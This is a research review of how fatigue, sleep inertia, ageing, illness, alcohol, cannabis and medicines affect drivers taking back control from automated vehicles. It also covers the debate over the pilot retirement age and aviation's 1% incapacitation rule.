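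*How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving* (Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, 2024) describes several studies of driver fatigue. In one by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers became more fatigued while watching a screen for the letter "p" than while doing a quiz, but their takeover times and their control of the vehicle afterwards did not differ. Feldhütter found the same when comparing drivers who played Tetris with drivers who did nothing.

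The choice of comparison group probably explains part of this. Tiredness slows an idle driver, while a driver playing Tetris has to stop playing and work out what the traffic is doing. If each handicap adds half a second, the experiment will show no difference between them, even though both drivers are slower than a rested one watching the road. Pan and colleagues found this trade-off in their review, where non-driving tasks relieved drowsiness but lengthened braking reaction times.

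Small samples are another likely reason. Suppose takeover times have a standard deviation of one second and fatigue adds 0.35 seconds, about the slowing that Zhang and colleagues measured. An experiment comparing two groups of 20 people would detect that difference only about one time in five.

Fatigue may also affect the quality of a takeover more than its speed. Khan (2025), in *Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, found that fatigue made drivers' steering less stable but didn't affect how quickly they responded. A loud alarm may rouse drowsy drivers enough to take the wheel promptly but not restore the fine control they need afterwards. If so, tired drivers should have most trouble when there is no alarm, as when a Level 2 system misses a hazard. The slow braking in Zhang's experiment, where the only signal was a roadside picture, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

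An average may hide the few drivers who become very tired or fall asleep. In another experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, a quarter of the drivers who did nothing showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep. Mahajan and colleagues compared drives with and without a talking assistant and found no significant difference in mean takeover time, but six drivers nodded off without the assistant and none with it.

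The null results suggest that moderate fatigue delays takeover by a few tenths of a second, or not measurably, when the alarm is clear and the situation simple. They are poor evidence that tired drivers take over safely. Pan and colleagues criticize researchers for mostly using a single takeover scenario and testing too little on real roads.

### Waking a driver who was allowed to sleep

Some designers would let the driver sleep, which is permitted at Level 4 but not at Level 3. In *The potential of napping in automated driving and user preferences*, an online study of 280 people, 40% said they intended to sleep during automated driving. Sleep relieves sleepiness, but waking is followed by a period of impaired performance called sleep inertia, which is a problem if the person then has to drive.

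Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. In evening sessions, they lay back in a simulator and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. The seat then moved upright, an alarm sounded and a voice told them that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. They pressed a button to take control after 16.4 seconds on average (standard deviation 6.4 seconds). A car at 110 km/h travels half a kilometre in that time. A Level 3 system that gives its user ten seconds to take over could not rely on someone in this state.

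The effect depended on the stage of sleep. Sleep without rapid eye movements has three stages, from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. During the takeover, the brains of people woken from N2 or N3 were still partly asleep, with almost twice as much slow-wave activity as those of people who were already awake when the alarm went off. Their bodies also reacted as if to an emergency, and in the next 30 seconds their hearts beat at 104 beats per minute, compared with 91 for the people who had been awake.

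In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) found that takeovers were clearly slower after light N1 sleep but not after N2 or N3. However, people woken from N2 or N3 made more driving errors. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that stress made them rush the takeover.

After waking, drivers take longer to return to normal driving than to make a first response. In *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021), 31 drivers took control 15 seconds after waking. They made more errors than when alert and kept their lane very badly for the first three minutes, during which a car at 110 km/h covers 5.5 kilometres. Their speed was less steady for at least ten minutes, the length of the test. *Resync* (2021), a paper on ways of waking passengers, cites earlier work by Wörle and colleagues in which 60 seconds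 was enough for a takeover after sleep, though evidently not enough for a return to normal driving.

Sleep inertia varies widely in duration. Wörle and colleagues say it can take up to 30 minutes to pass. A review for EASA, the European aviation safety agency, found 45 studies that measured its duration, and the shortest result was zero. Much seems to depend on how tired people were beforehand. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020), which tested people without sleep loss after a short afternoon nap, found no significant impairment. The drivers in the studies by Wörle and Tomzig had usually slept about four hours the night before. Their results may overstate the risk for a rested commuter, but that level of sleep loss is realistic for the people most likely to fall asleep in a car.

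A driver who has just woken from a nap may still drive better than a sleepy driver who has stayed awake. *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior* (Wörle, Metz and colleagues) found that, in simulated ten-minute drives, drivers soon recovered their lane keeping after a nap and slowed down to compensate until they did. Sleepy drivers who had not napped neither improved their lane keeping nor slowed down. Recovery isn't always so quick. *Sleep in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2024) found that driving stayed at a fairly constant low level after waking, while sleepy drivers got steadily worse.

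A car that permits naps should therefore plan well ahead for when to end them. If the automation can only operate as far as a known exit, the car should wake the driver at least ten minutes before reaching it, or about 18 kilometres at 110 km/h. Aviation guidance recommends that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, which would be 28 to 37 kilometres at that speed. The car should also check that the driver hasn't gone back to sleep, and could keep assisting with lane keeping for the first few minutes of manual driving. If the automation reaches a limit unexpectedly, there is no time for these steps, so the car has to be able to stop safely by itself.

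A timer that ends every nap after 20 minutes is not a dependable safeguard against sleep inertia. Sleep stage predicted inertia better than nap length did, and people under high sleep pressure can reach deep sleep (N3) sooner. A nap length that suits a rested driver could therefore wake an exhausted one from deep sleep. The worst cases have also had little testing, since only three of the awakenings in Tomzig's experiment were from N3 and none came after a full night's sleep.

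### Which remedies work

Only sleep reduces sleep pressure, but a nap does not replace a night's sleep. Neuroscience News' *Short Naps Don't Relieve Sleep Deprivation* reports a Michigan State University study in which naps of up to 60 minutes did not make up for a sleepless night, although people who got more deep sleep were less impaired. Waking from deep sleep also tends to cause the worst sleep inertia, so drivers need to wait longest before driving after the most restorative naps. A driver who is badly short of sleep should sleep in a parked car or not make the journey.

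Caffeine blocks the brain's response to adenosine, a chemical that builds up with time awake. It usually takes about half an hour to work and wears off over several hours, after which the person still needs sleep. It can help someone stay awake long enough to reach a safe place to sleep, but a schedule that depends on it has no safety margin.

Bright light makes people more alert at night and, over several days, can shift the body clock. It is useful in a control room, but in a vehicle at night it makes the dark road harder to see. None of the 12 experiments that Loew and colleagues reviewed tested caffeine or light, so any estimate of their effect on takeovers from automation is extrapolated from other settings.

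Breaks work best against active fatigue. For passive fatigue, what the person does during the break matters more than stopping. Zhang's participants stopped every ten minutes to fill in a form and still showed signs of fatigue. Scheduled periods of manual driving look more promising, since Pan and colleagues found they helped drivers stay alert and resume steering sooner. Drivers' traditional remedies, such as opening a window or putting on the radio, help for only 10 to 20 minutes, according to research on manual driving cited by Loew and colleagues.

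Of the ways to prevent fatigue, engaging non-driving tasks have the most evidence. The meta-analysis in Coyne's thesis found that such tasks raised drivers' physiological arousal during conditional automation, but the type of task matters. In a real-world study by Weinbeer and colleagues, drivers became sleepier while listening to relaxing music, but those who typed dictated words or exercised with a hand-held fitness device never reached 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Feldhütter found that Tetris prevented fatigue better than letting drivers choose their own activity, as people who buy a Level 3 car will do.

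Listening to music may help drivers stay alert while they watch the road. In a third group tested by Flynn-Evans and colleagues, people who listened to their own playlists had no more lapses after supervising the automated drive than after driving by hand. But they still felt sleepier and had more slow rolling eye movements during the automated drive than during the manual one, so the music seems to have masked only part of their sleepiness.

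These tasks also affect the driving that follows. Khan found that moderate engagement in a task partly offset fatigue's effect on steering, but gaming disrupted lane keeping more than fatigue alone did. Handheld devices also delay the takeover. For a rested Level 3 user on a long, dull stretch, the best choice is probably a task that requires regular responses but is easy to drop, such as a spoken quiz or a conversation. Mahajan's assistant, which spoke every three minutes, fits that description, and drivers who used it got their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals sooner.

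Drivers can't do tasks on a screen at Level 2, so it may be better to make the driving itself more rewarding. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment on manual driving in which a game rewarded people for driving well. These drivers reported fatigue later and drifted out of their lane less often. A trial would need to test whether points for good monitoring have the same effects on people supervising automation, and the participants should include people who have slept six hours.

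## Age and the ability to take back control

The effects of ageing are lasting, unlike tiredness, which sleep relieves, so designers have to allow for them on every trip. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are. Only five of the 14 simulator studies of conditional automation in a 2022 review showed poorer takeovers by older drivers than by younger ones. An analysis of 129 takeover studies found no consistent effect of age.

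### Where ageing slows a takeover

A takeover is a chain of steps, and ageing can slow most of them.

| Change with age | Step it slows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast sensitivity | Finding the hazard after looking up | A grey car on wet tarmac is harder to pick out |
| Slower recovery from glare | Seeing the road after a bright light | Headlights, or a bright screen at night, hide detail for longer |
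| Slower processing | Understanding the traffic and choosing an action | Judging whether a gap in the next lane is big enough |
| Costlier task switching | Dropping the non-driving task | The driver's mind is still on the book |
| Stiffer neck and slower limbs | Checking blind spots, reaching the wheel and pedals | A quick glance over the shoulder becomes a slow or partial one |

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured mental differences between 35 people over 65 and 35 people under 35 in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*. When participants only had to press a key for a particular letter, the older group was nearly as fast as the younger one (482 and 459 milliseconds). When they had to compare each letter with the one two steps earlier, the older group took 728 milliseconds and got 75% right, while the younger group took 604 milliseconds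 and got 90% right. Switching between two rules for sorting numbers added 224 milliseconds to older people's responses and 156 to younger people's. A simple reaction-time test would therefore miss much of the effect of ageing. But these differences are only about a tenth of a second, and some of the age gaps in takeover time are more than a second, so physical movement and caution probably matter too.

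Many older drivers compensate by avoiding night driving, heavy traffic, bad weather and unfamiliar routes. This is harder with a Level 3 car, because drivers can't choose when to take over and must do so wherever the automation reaches its limits, perhaps at roadworks. They can still slow down once they have control. Khan found that older adults were slower in laboratory tasks but took over about as well as younger ones, and suggested that their lower driving speed was the likely reason.

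### What the age comparisons found

In *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016) found no difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers. The older drivers braked more often and harder, and kept a longer time to collision. Heavier traffic affected both groups equally, as did answering questions on a hands-free phone.

Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, suspected that such tasks had not fully disengaged people from driving. They compared 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 with 37 aged 20 to 35. Each person did one simulated drive watching the road and another reading aloud from a tablet mounted 45 degrees to the left. After a minute of automated driving, a stationary car blocked the lane and the system asked the driver to take over. Drivers had 20 seconds to do so, compared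 with 4.5 to 7.5 seconds in earlier studies of older drivers, and there was no other traffic. The table gives the average results in seconds.

| Measure | Younger, watching | Younger, reading | Older, watching | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet back in position | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 2.92 |
| First steering or pedal input | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 4.47 |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 6.58 | 7.41 | 6.56 | 10.09 |
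| Time to collision on leaving the lane | 10.53 | 10.14 | 11.96 | 8.68 |

Older drivers who had been watching the road were as quick as younger ones. Reading delayed older drivers' first input by 2.1 seconds and younger drivers' by 0.5 seconds. About 1.5 seconds of the older drivers' delay came before they were back in the driving position. They then took an extra 1.4 seconds to signal the lane change, which suggests that they were also slower to decide what to do.

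Li and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation linked to one factor after setting the other factors aside. For takeover time, it was 0.11 for age, 0.47 for whether drivers had been reading or watching, and 0.25 for the combination of the two. Older drivers steered less steadily than younger drivers and reached higher peak accelerations (2.95 m/s², compared with 2.26 m/s²). Nobody crashed, and the only near miss involved an older driver who had been reading.

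The older group's times also varied more. After removing the difference between the two tasks, the standard deviation works out at about 1.3 seconds for older drivers and 0.8 seconds for younger ones. If the spread was the same in both tasks, an older driver who was reading and was two standard deviations slower than average would need about 7 seconds to make a first input, while the equivalent younger driver would need less than 5. A seven-second time budget that looks adequate for the average older driver would leave the slower one no time to manoeuvre.

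*Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) compared 42 drivers averaging 65.5 years old with 40 averaging 37.2 on longer drives under partial automation. Some participants watched the road, while others could do something else if they wished. Hazards appeared after 7.5 and 38.5 minutes. The older drivers took over more slowly, reached higher peak accelerations and wandered more in their lane. They were also less drowsy and spent less time looking at other tasks, so neither drowsiness nor distraction explains their slower takeovers.

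Peng and colleagues gave drivers only four seconds to avoid a stationary truck, with traffic in the next lane. Steering angle varied more in the older group, with a standard deviation of 25.6 degrees compared with 19.8 in the younger group. That difference is about two-thirds of the standard deviation between people. Time to collision did not differ significantly with age, although the paper describes older drivers as more conservative. The better evidence of caution is that only 6 of the 35 older drivers pressed the accelerator after the request to take back control when they had been doing a listening task, compared with 15 of the 35 younger drivers.

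### Why the results disagree

Most of these experiments tested healthy volunteers. Li and colleagues recruited some of their older participants through a user group for older drivers, which people who struggle with headlights or get lost are less likely to join. Studies that recruit healthier people probably underestimate the effect of age, but because they share this bias, it doesn't explain much of the disagreement between them. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) included older adults with cognitive impairment, but it analysed their facial expressions and left the link with driving performance to later work.

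The choice of younger volunteers may also hide part of the effect of age. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 28 of the 37 younger drivers drove less than 6,000 miles a year, compared with 16 of the 39 older ones, so the older drivers were generally more practised.

Li and colleagues found a large gap in takeover time between older and younger drivers even when 20 seconds were available. This suggests that older drivers don't simply need longer, since that should make the gap widest when time is short. Some of their delay may have been deliberate. When a crash is seconds away, nearly everyone grabs the wheel at once, and age may affect the steering more than the speed of response. Extra time can still help older drivers. In an experiment by Clark and Feng, they responded faster with 7.5 seconds available than with 4.5, while younger drivers did not.

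The type of task explains more. Li and colleagues tested the same people with and without a reading task, and the age gap in takeover time appeared only when they had been reading. The hands-free call in the experiment by Körber and colleagues left drivers' eyes and hands free. But Miller and colleagues found no age effect even when people read from a tablet in their hands, perhaps because they could look up whenever they liked. The drivers in the 2024 study were slower despite being less distracted, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

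Researchers also score the same behaviour differently. The older drivers in Körber and colleagues' study braked hard and kept a larger margin, which looks safe if no vehicle is close behind. Li and colleagues treated high acceleration as a sign of a poor takeover. The 2022 review concluded that older drivers were slower overall in most of its 14 studies, but that findings on takeover quality conflicted. A count of five out of 14 therefore shouldn't reassure a designer who is setting a time budget.

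### Age or measured ability

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) looked for abilities that predict a successful takeover. In a simulator, 113 drivers aged 20 to 60 read scrolling text for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car requested a takeover. At that point it was eight seconds from reaching a stationary vehicle, and two faster cars were approaching in the next lane. Fifty drivers collided with another vehicle.

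Drivers did better if they had good spatial memory, could follow a moving target accurately with a mouse, and drove more miles a year. Neither age nor years since passing the driving test helped predict how well they did. Oddly, people who were better at ignoring distractions were more likely to crash, perhaps because they were concentrating harder on the text.

The model built from these measures was right for 71% of drivers. As a screening test, it would have passed 70 people, 20 of whom crashed, and rejected 43, 13 of whom had coped. Screening would therefore have cut the crash rate from 44% to 29%. The model would probably do worse with new drivers, because the researchers chose it from 32,767 candidates using the same drivers it was tested on. They also excluded five people for technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control or not responding. Such takeovers are the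 failures that are most important for a screening test to catch. The experiment included nobody over 60, so it can't show whether age matters at 75.

Peng and colleagues did test older people, and found that participants with poorer working memory or task switching steered less steadily. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.29, which account for 7% to 8% of the variation in steadiness. But the analysis combined both age groups, and the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.3 between age group and steadiness, so the tests predicted steadiness no better than age group did.

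Neither an age limit nor a short battery of cognitive tests is a good way to decide who can be the fallback user of a private car. It makes more sense to design the system for slow responses and test it with people likely to respond slowly. The sample should include licensed drivers in their seventies and eighties, people with stiff necks or poor night vision, and people of all ages who rarely drive. They should do a task that occupies their eyes and hands, and the results should show the slowest responses in each group. The sample also needs to be large enough to include people with uncommon difficulties. If one older driver in 20 has a serious difficulty, a sample of 39 older drivers has about a one in seven chance of including none of them.

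Interface changes can help older drivers even when the car has no information about the driver's age. Li (2019), in *Investigating Older Drivers’ Takeover Performance and Requirements*, interviewed 24 older drivers and used their answers to design three interfaces. The most helpful one showed the vehicle's status together with the reason for the takeover, so the driver has less to work out about what is wrong. Zeeb and colleagues found that drivers took over better after reading from a mounted tablet than from a handheld one, so a fixed screen is a sensible choice, preferably one that dims at night. For takeovers that can be scheduled, such as at a known motorway exit, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) supports requests that arrive in stages and combine different kinds of signal. A staged request gives slower drivers time to put things down before they have to act.

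### The dispute over the pilot retirement age

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets an age limit of 65 for airline pilots on international commercial flights with more than one pilot. According to a paper from the airline association IATA, published by ICAO (2022), the first international limit was 45, in 1919. ICAO raised its limit from 60 to 65 in 2006, and in 2025 IATA proposed 67. Skores (2025) reported in *International Organization rejects increasing mandatory commercial pilot retirement age* that ICAO rejected the proposal on 3 October 2025.

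IATA argued that the 2006 increase in the age limit had caused no rise in problems, and pointed out that Australia, Canada and New Zealand have no upper limit. FlightGlobal reports that IATA also cited two decades of medical studies and a worldwide shortage of pilots. The shortage gives airlines a commercial interest in the change. In the US, 40.4% of pilots are 55 or older, according to CAPA's *IATA* (2026). Canada, five other states and IATA asked ICAO members to consider what safety measures could accompany raising or removing the limit.

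In *Experienced Pilots Advancing Safety Calls for Renewed U.S. Representation at ICAO* (2026), the campaign group EPAS wants regulators to judge pilots by individual medical and performance assessments. It notes that some pilots already return to work under strict supervision after medical or behavioural health problems, whereas pilots over the age limit get no individual assessment.

Opponents of a higher pilot retirement age, including India, China, Iran and pilots' associations, raised concerns about health, cognitive decline and the lack of conclusive data, according to FLYING's *What Different Nations Are Saying About Raising Pilot Retirement Age*. ALPA, a US-based pilots' union, said in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025) that medical science and the available data did not support an increase. The union has an interest in the outcome, since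 retirements open up promotions for younger members.

Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Supporters think 20 years without visible harm justifies a further two-year increase in the age limit. But airline accidents are so rare that even a substantial rise in risk among pilots in their early sixties might not show up in the records, and those still flying at that age are the ones who kept passing their medicals. Opponents want evidence of safety first, which is hard to collect while the limit keeps older pilots out of most international cockpits. A survey briefing by ICAO (2025) supports part of each case. It lists both a probability of risk that increases with age and individual variability, and it calls for a standard based on risk and evidence.

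The limit remains under discussion. IATA says the ICAO Assembly broadly supported collecting more data, and the next Assembly is in 2028. EPAS (2026) said in April that ICAO was still reviewing the limit, though this is a campaigner's account.

Functional testing is more promising for pilots than for motorists because airlines already test pilots in simulators. An examiner can watch a pilot take over from a failed autopilot, which is much closer to the job than a memory test. A good result can't rule out sudden incapacity before the next check, but a second pilot provides some protection against that. A remote operator working alone has no such backup. An employer who drops an age limit for remote operators would need to test operators of every age regularly on realistic takeovers, with a pass mark based on how much time the vehicle gives them to take control.

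## Illness, medicines, alcohol and sudden incapacity

Impairment from illness or drugs can be stable, fluctuating or sudden, and each type needs different safeguards. A stable impairment, such as an arm weakened by a stroke, is present on every trip, so a doctor or driving examiner can find it in advance. A fluctuating impairment, such as low blood sugar or drunkenness, comes and goes within hours. Someone who passed a medical months ago may therefore be unfit today, and only a check shortly before or during the journey will reveal this. Sudden incapacity, such as a seizure or cardiac arrest, can occur minutes after someone passes such a check. Screening makes it less common, but when it happens, safety depends on a second person or on a vehicle that can stop by itself.

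### Medical conditions

| Condition | Usual pattern | Likely effect on a takeover | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | Fluctuating, controllable | Sleepiness while monitoring | Diagnosis and regular treatment |
| Diabetes treated with insulin | Fluctuating, occasionally sudden | Slow decisions, confusion, collapse | Glucose checks before and during the trip |
| Epilepsy | Sudden | No response, then confusion | A seizure-free period, automatic stopping |
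| Heart disease | Sudden | No response | Screening, automatic stopping or a second person |
| Parkinson's disease | Stable and fluctuating | Slow movement and task switching | Tests at bad hours as well as good ones |
| Mild cognitive impairment | Stable over weeks, may worsen over years | Slow understanding of the traffic | Repeated practical tests |
| Attention deficit disorder (ADHD) | Stable, but varies with medication | Distraction on dull stretches | Treatment, attention monitoring |

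Almost all the evidence on these conditions comes from manual driving, and it may not transfer to takeovers.

In sleep apnoea, the airway repeatedly closes during the night and the person wakes unrefreshed. Studies of manual driving generally find that untreated apnoea raises the risk of a crash, often by a factor of two or more. The effect on supervision may be greater, since Flynn-Evans and colleagues found that supervising automation brings out sleepiness that manual driving masks. The usual treatment is a machine that keeps the airway open with air pressure and records its hours of use, so a doctor can check whether a driver is using it.

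People who take insulin can develop low blood sugar, which slows thinking and sometimes gives no warning. British guidance tells drivers on insulin to measure their glucose within two hours before setting off and every two hours while driving, and to stop if it falls below 4 millimoles per litre. They should wait until 45 minutes after it returns to normal before driving again, because the brain recovers more slowly than blood glucose. A Level 3 car at 110 km/h covers over 80 kilometres in 45 minutes, so a user who takes glucose tablets only when the takeover request sounds will not recover in time to take over safely.

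Parkinson's disease slows movement, and symptoms return when a dose of medicine runs out, an effect called wearing-off. *Driving Abilities and Wearing-Off in Parkinson's Disease* (Marano, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in a driving simulator. *Cognitive alterations related to driving performance in Parkinson's disease* (Cerezo-Zarzuelo, Sánchez-Cuesta and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to look for changes in thinking that affect driving. No published study appears to have tested takeovers by people with Parkinson's, and anyone running such a test would have to time it carefully. If a person has symptoms for two of 16 waking hours, a single test at a random time has a one in eight chance of coinciding with them. The real chance is probably lower, since patients tend to book appointments for their better hours.

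Mild cognitive impairment means problems with memory or thinking that go beyond normal ageing but still allow independent living. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* studied facial expressions and included people with cognitive impairment. Participants practised a takeover during a 10-minute familiarisation drive, and on a later visit did two 12-minute automated drives with scheduled rests. The short drives helped limit simulator sickness, but they would probably overstate the ability of someone whose main difficulty is remembering, after an hour of reading, what the alarm means.

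For ADHD, the best evidence concerns medication. Chang and colleagues (2017) used American insurance records to compare the same people in months with and without medication. In months with medication, men had 38% fewer crashes that led to emergency treatment, and women had 42% fewer. A short-acting tablet taken at breakfast may have worn off by the drive home, when a long automated stretch is boring and the driver is allowed to do something else. The evidence on takeovers is too limited to show how much this matters.

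### Alcohol

Alcohol is the only drug with usable evidence on takeovers, and nearly all of it comes from one experiment. In *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving*, Dong, Cha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 53 articles published before their September 2021 search and counted two on automated driving. One studied takeovers. The other, by Berthelon and Gineyt, seems to use "automated" for the habitual parts of ordinary driving, such as keeping in lane.

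In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested 36 people in a simulator with a placebo or with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% or 0.08%. Participants did a simple task while the car drove itself. They had to take over when they heard a spoken message and saw a picture of hands grabbing the wheel, in seven situations including a pedestrian crossing. At 0.08%, they took significantly longer to take over and controlled speed and steering less well. At 0.05%, fewer measures were worse, and those differences were not statistically significant.

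An experiment with 36 people can easily miss a modest effect, so the result at 0.05% doesn't show that this amount is harmless. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, participants were healthy people who had at least one drink a month and at most 14 a week, which excluded heavy drinkers and people who almost never drink. In the manual-driving studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, binge drinkers felt less sedated and more confident about driving than other people after the same dose.

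Drunk drivers may also lack the caution that helps older drivers compensate for slow takeovers. Dong and colleagues describe a manual-driving experiment by Harrison and Fillmore in which sober drivers slowed down when given a second task, but drivers who had been drinking did not. Drinkers also tend to underestimate how drunk they are.

Dong and colleagues recommend alcohol interlocks, which unlock the car only if the driver's breath alcohol is below a set limit. On a long automated trip this check may come too early, because blood alcohol can keep rising for an hour or so after the last drink. A driver could pass the test before setting off and be over the limit when taking over at the motorway exit. A second breath test before a planned takeover would catch this, but there is no time for one when the driver has to take over unexpectedly.

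### Cannabis and sedating medicines

No published experiment appears to have tested takeovers after cannabis use. UC San Diego's *Flowered Steering* describes a manual-driving trial in which participants smoked as they would at home, using either a placebo or a cigarette containing 5.9% or 13.4% THC, the main intoxicating ingredient in cannabis. THC worsened a combined score for lane keeping, car following and divided attention. The effect was greatest 30 and 90 minutes after smoking and had disappeared by four and a half hours. About half of the people who took THC were impaired.

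The Carlat Report's *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety* notes that the two strengths of cannabis had similar effects, perhaps because people inhaled less of the stronger one. The share of the THC groups willing to drive rose from 47.5% at 30 minutes to 68.6% at 90 minutes, when their driving was still worse than the placebo group's. Asking users whether they feel ready to take over would therefore be a poor safeguard.

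Studies using fixed doses had similar results. In *Cannabidiol (CBD) content in vaporized cannabis does not prevent tetrahydrocannabinol (THC)-induced impairment*, 14 people inhaled vapour from 125 mg of cannabis containing 11% THC, or about 14 mg of THC. They weaved more when following another car and did worse on a divided attention test, but other driving measures hardly changed. In an on-road trial reported by Physician's Weekly, Jan Ramaekers and colleagues found modest impairment 40 to 100 minutes after inhalation, similar to that at 0.05% blood alcohol.

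Cannabis may affect a takeover more than that comparison and the non-significant result for 0.05% alcohol together suggest. The participants in the road trial were already driving, whereas someone taking over has to stop one activity and start another. This relies more on divided attention and task switching, which cannabis may affect more than it affects steering.

Edible cannabis acts later than smoked cannabis. In a simulator trial reported by AJMC (2026), regular users drove worse two and five hours after eating it, but not after 24 hours. Higher doses had larger effects, and drivers were impaired even when their blood THC was at or below common legal limits of 2 or 5 nanograms per millilitre. A person who eats cannabis just before a two-hour automated trip could feel fine at the start and be impaired when they have to take over driving.

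Some legal medicines impair driving as much as alcohol does. In *Effects of fexofenadine, diphenhydramine, and alcohol on driver performance*, Weiler, Bloomfield and colleagues had 40 people with hay fever drive manually in a simulator for an hour after each of four treatments. NEJM Clinician's *Sedating Antihistamines* lists these as 50 mg of diphenhydramine (an older, sedating antihistamine), 60 mg of fexofenadine (a non-sedating one), enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol concentration of about 0.1%, and a placebo. People drove worst after diphenhydramine, and about as well after fexofenadine as after the placebo.

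The maker of fexofenadine part-funded the trial, so an independent repeat would be useful. Participants' feelings of drowsiness were only weakly related to how badly they drove, which suggests they couldn't rely on feeling sleepy as a warning. No study seems to have tested how sedating antihistamines affect takeovers. Given how supervising automation affects people who are short of sleep, diphenhydramine may well do more harm on a quiet automated journey than in busy manual driving. The simplest precaution for a professional operator is to ask a pharmacist for a non-sedating alternative.

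### The claim that automation will take impaired people home

An automated vehicle can safely carry a drunk, blind or seriously ill person if it can complete the trip without that person's help. A Level 4 taxi that serves the whole route can do this, but a Level 2 or 3 car can't. In a fatal crash in Philadelphia in 2024, an intoxicated driver was using a partial automation system.

The road network also limits the benefit. Suppose a drunk driver makes a 50-kilometre trip with 40 kilometres on a motorway, and each kilometre on ordinary roads is four times as risky as one on the motorway. Without automation, the trip has 40 units of risk on the motorway and 40 on the other roads. If automation removes all the motorway risk, the driver still has to drive the other 10 kilometres, so the total risk falls by only half. If twice as many people then drive home drunk because they trust the car, there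 will be as many crashes as before. That is a real possibility, since US drivers already made 147 million alcohol-impaired trips in 2018, according to figures cited by Dong and colleagues.

The claim is stronger for stable physical disabilities. A driver who uses hand controls may be a good fallback user, provided the controls are within reach and there is enough time to get to them. But for someone who has unpredictable seizures, only a vehicle that never needs a human driver restores the freedom to travel alone.

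### Aviation's 1% rule

Average takeover times are of little use for assessing sudden incapacity, because the person either responds normally or doesn't respond at all. The probability of incapacity is more useful. Aviation doctors use the 1% rule to decide how much risk to accept, and the chapter *Flight Crew Incapacitation* in ICAO's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* (2012) explains how they derived it.

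Some countries aimed for no more than one fatal accident from any cause in 10 million flying hours. They allotted a tenth of that risk to human failure and a tenth of human failure to medical incapacity, which left one fatal accident per billion hours. The rate for a pilot at the 1% limit is

R = h × c × f

where h is the pilot's hourly risk of incapacity, c is the share of flight time in which incapacity is dangerous, and f is the chance that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft. A risk of 1% a year, divided by 8,760 hours, gives h = 1.1 per million. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.01, R is 1.1 per billion, close to the target.

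The value of c assumes a one-hour flight whose first and last three minutes are critical. The value of f is a cautious estimate from a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984. In about 800 cases, a pilot feigned incapacity at a critical moment with no other major failure, and the simulated aircraft crashed about once in 400. The rule assumes one crash in 100 because pilots in a simulator half expect trouble. This margin is smaller than it looks because one in 400 implies only two crashes, and with so few, the true rate in the simulator could plausibly have been as high as one in 110.

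Having two pilots at the 1% limit also doubles the chance that one of them falls ill, so the rate for the flight is about 2.3 per billion. The rule is also based on the assumption that the same cause won't disable both pilots. Food poisoning may affect both, which is why ICAO recommends separate meals. Smoke and fumes may also affect both, and the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, lists them among the most common causes of pilot incapacity.

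Estimates of incapacitation risk work better for sudden collapse than for subtle illness. In a survey of more than 3,000 airline pilots, about 30% said they had been incapacitated in flight at some point. Three-quarters of the cases were stomach and bowel problems, which a medical examination can't predict. A pilot with a subtle problem may look well and keep working, but perform badly. Crews therefore suspect incapacity when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one message about a significant departure from the normal flight path or procedure.

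Not every regulator uses the 1% limit. Canada has accepted 2% a year, or 5% for pilots who fly with a certified safety copilot. In the US, the Transportation Research Board's *Determining the acceptable pilot incapacitation rate for FAA class 1 medical certificates* describes a project to check the rule's assumptions and recalculate the limit.

### What changes without the second pilot

Removing the second pilot makes the risk 1,000 times as high. In a two-pilot aircraft, incapacity in the cruise is survivable because the other pilot can land. If nobody else can land the aircraft, lasting incapacity at any point in the flight is fatal, so c and f both become 1. The table assumes that each pilot has a 1% risk of incapacity a year, and it counts the incapacity of only one pilot.

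| Arrangement | c | f | Fatal accidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots, one-hour flight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Two pilots, ten-hour flight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| One pilot, no backup | 1 | 1 | 1,100 |
| One pilot, automatic landing that fails once in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 11 |

A lone pilot without a backup would meet the target only if the risk of incapacity were about one in 100,000 a year. No medical examination can establish a risk that low, even for a fit 30-year-old. The ICAO manual therefore excludes solo pilots in public transport from the 1% rule, and ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) makes the same objection to leaving one pilot alone in the cruise. To replace the second pilot, an automatic landing system could fail no more than about once in 1,000 incapacities and would have to detect when a pilot is confused but still pressing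 buttons.

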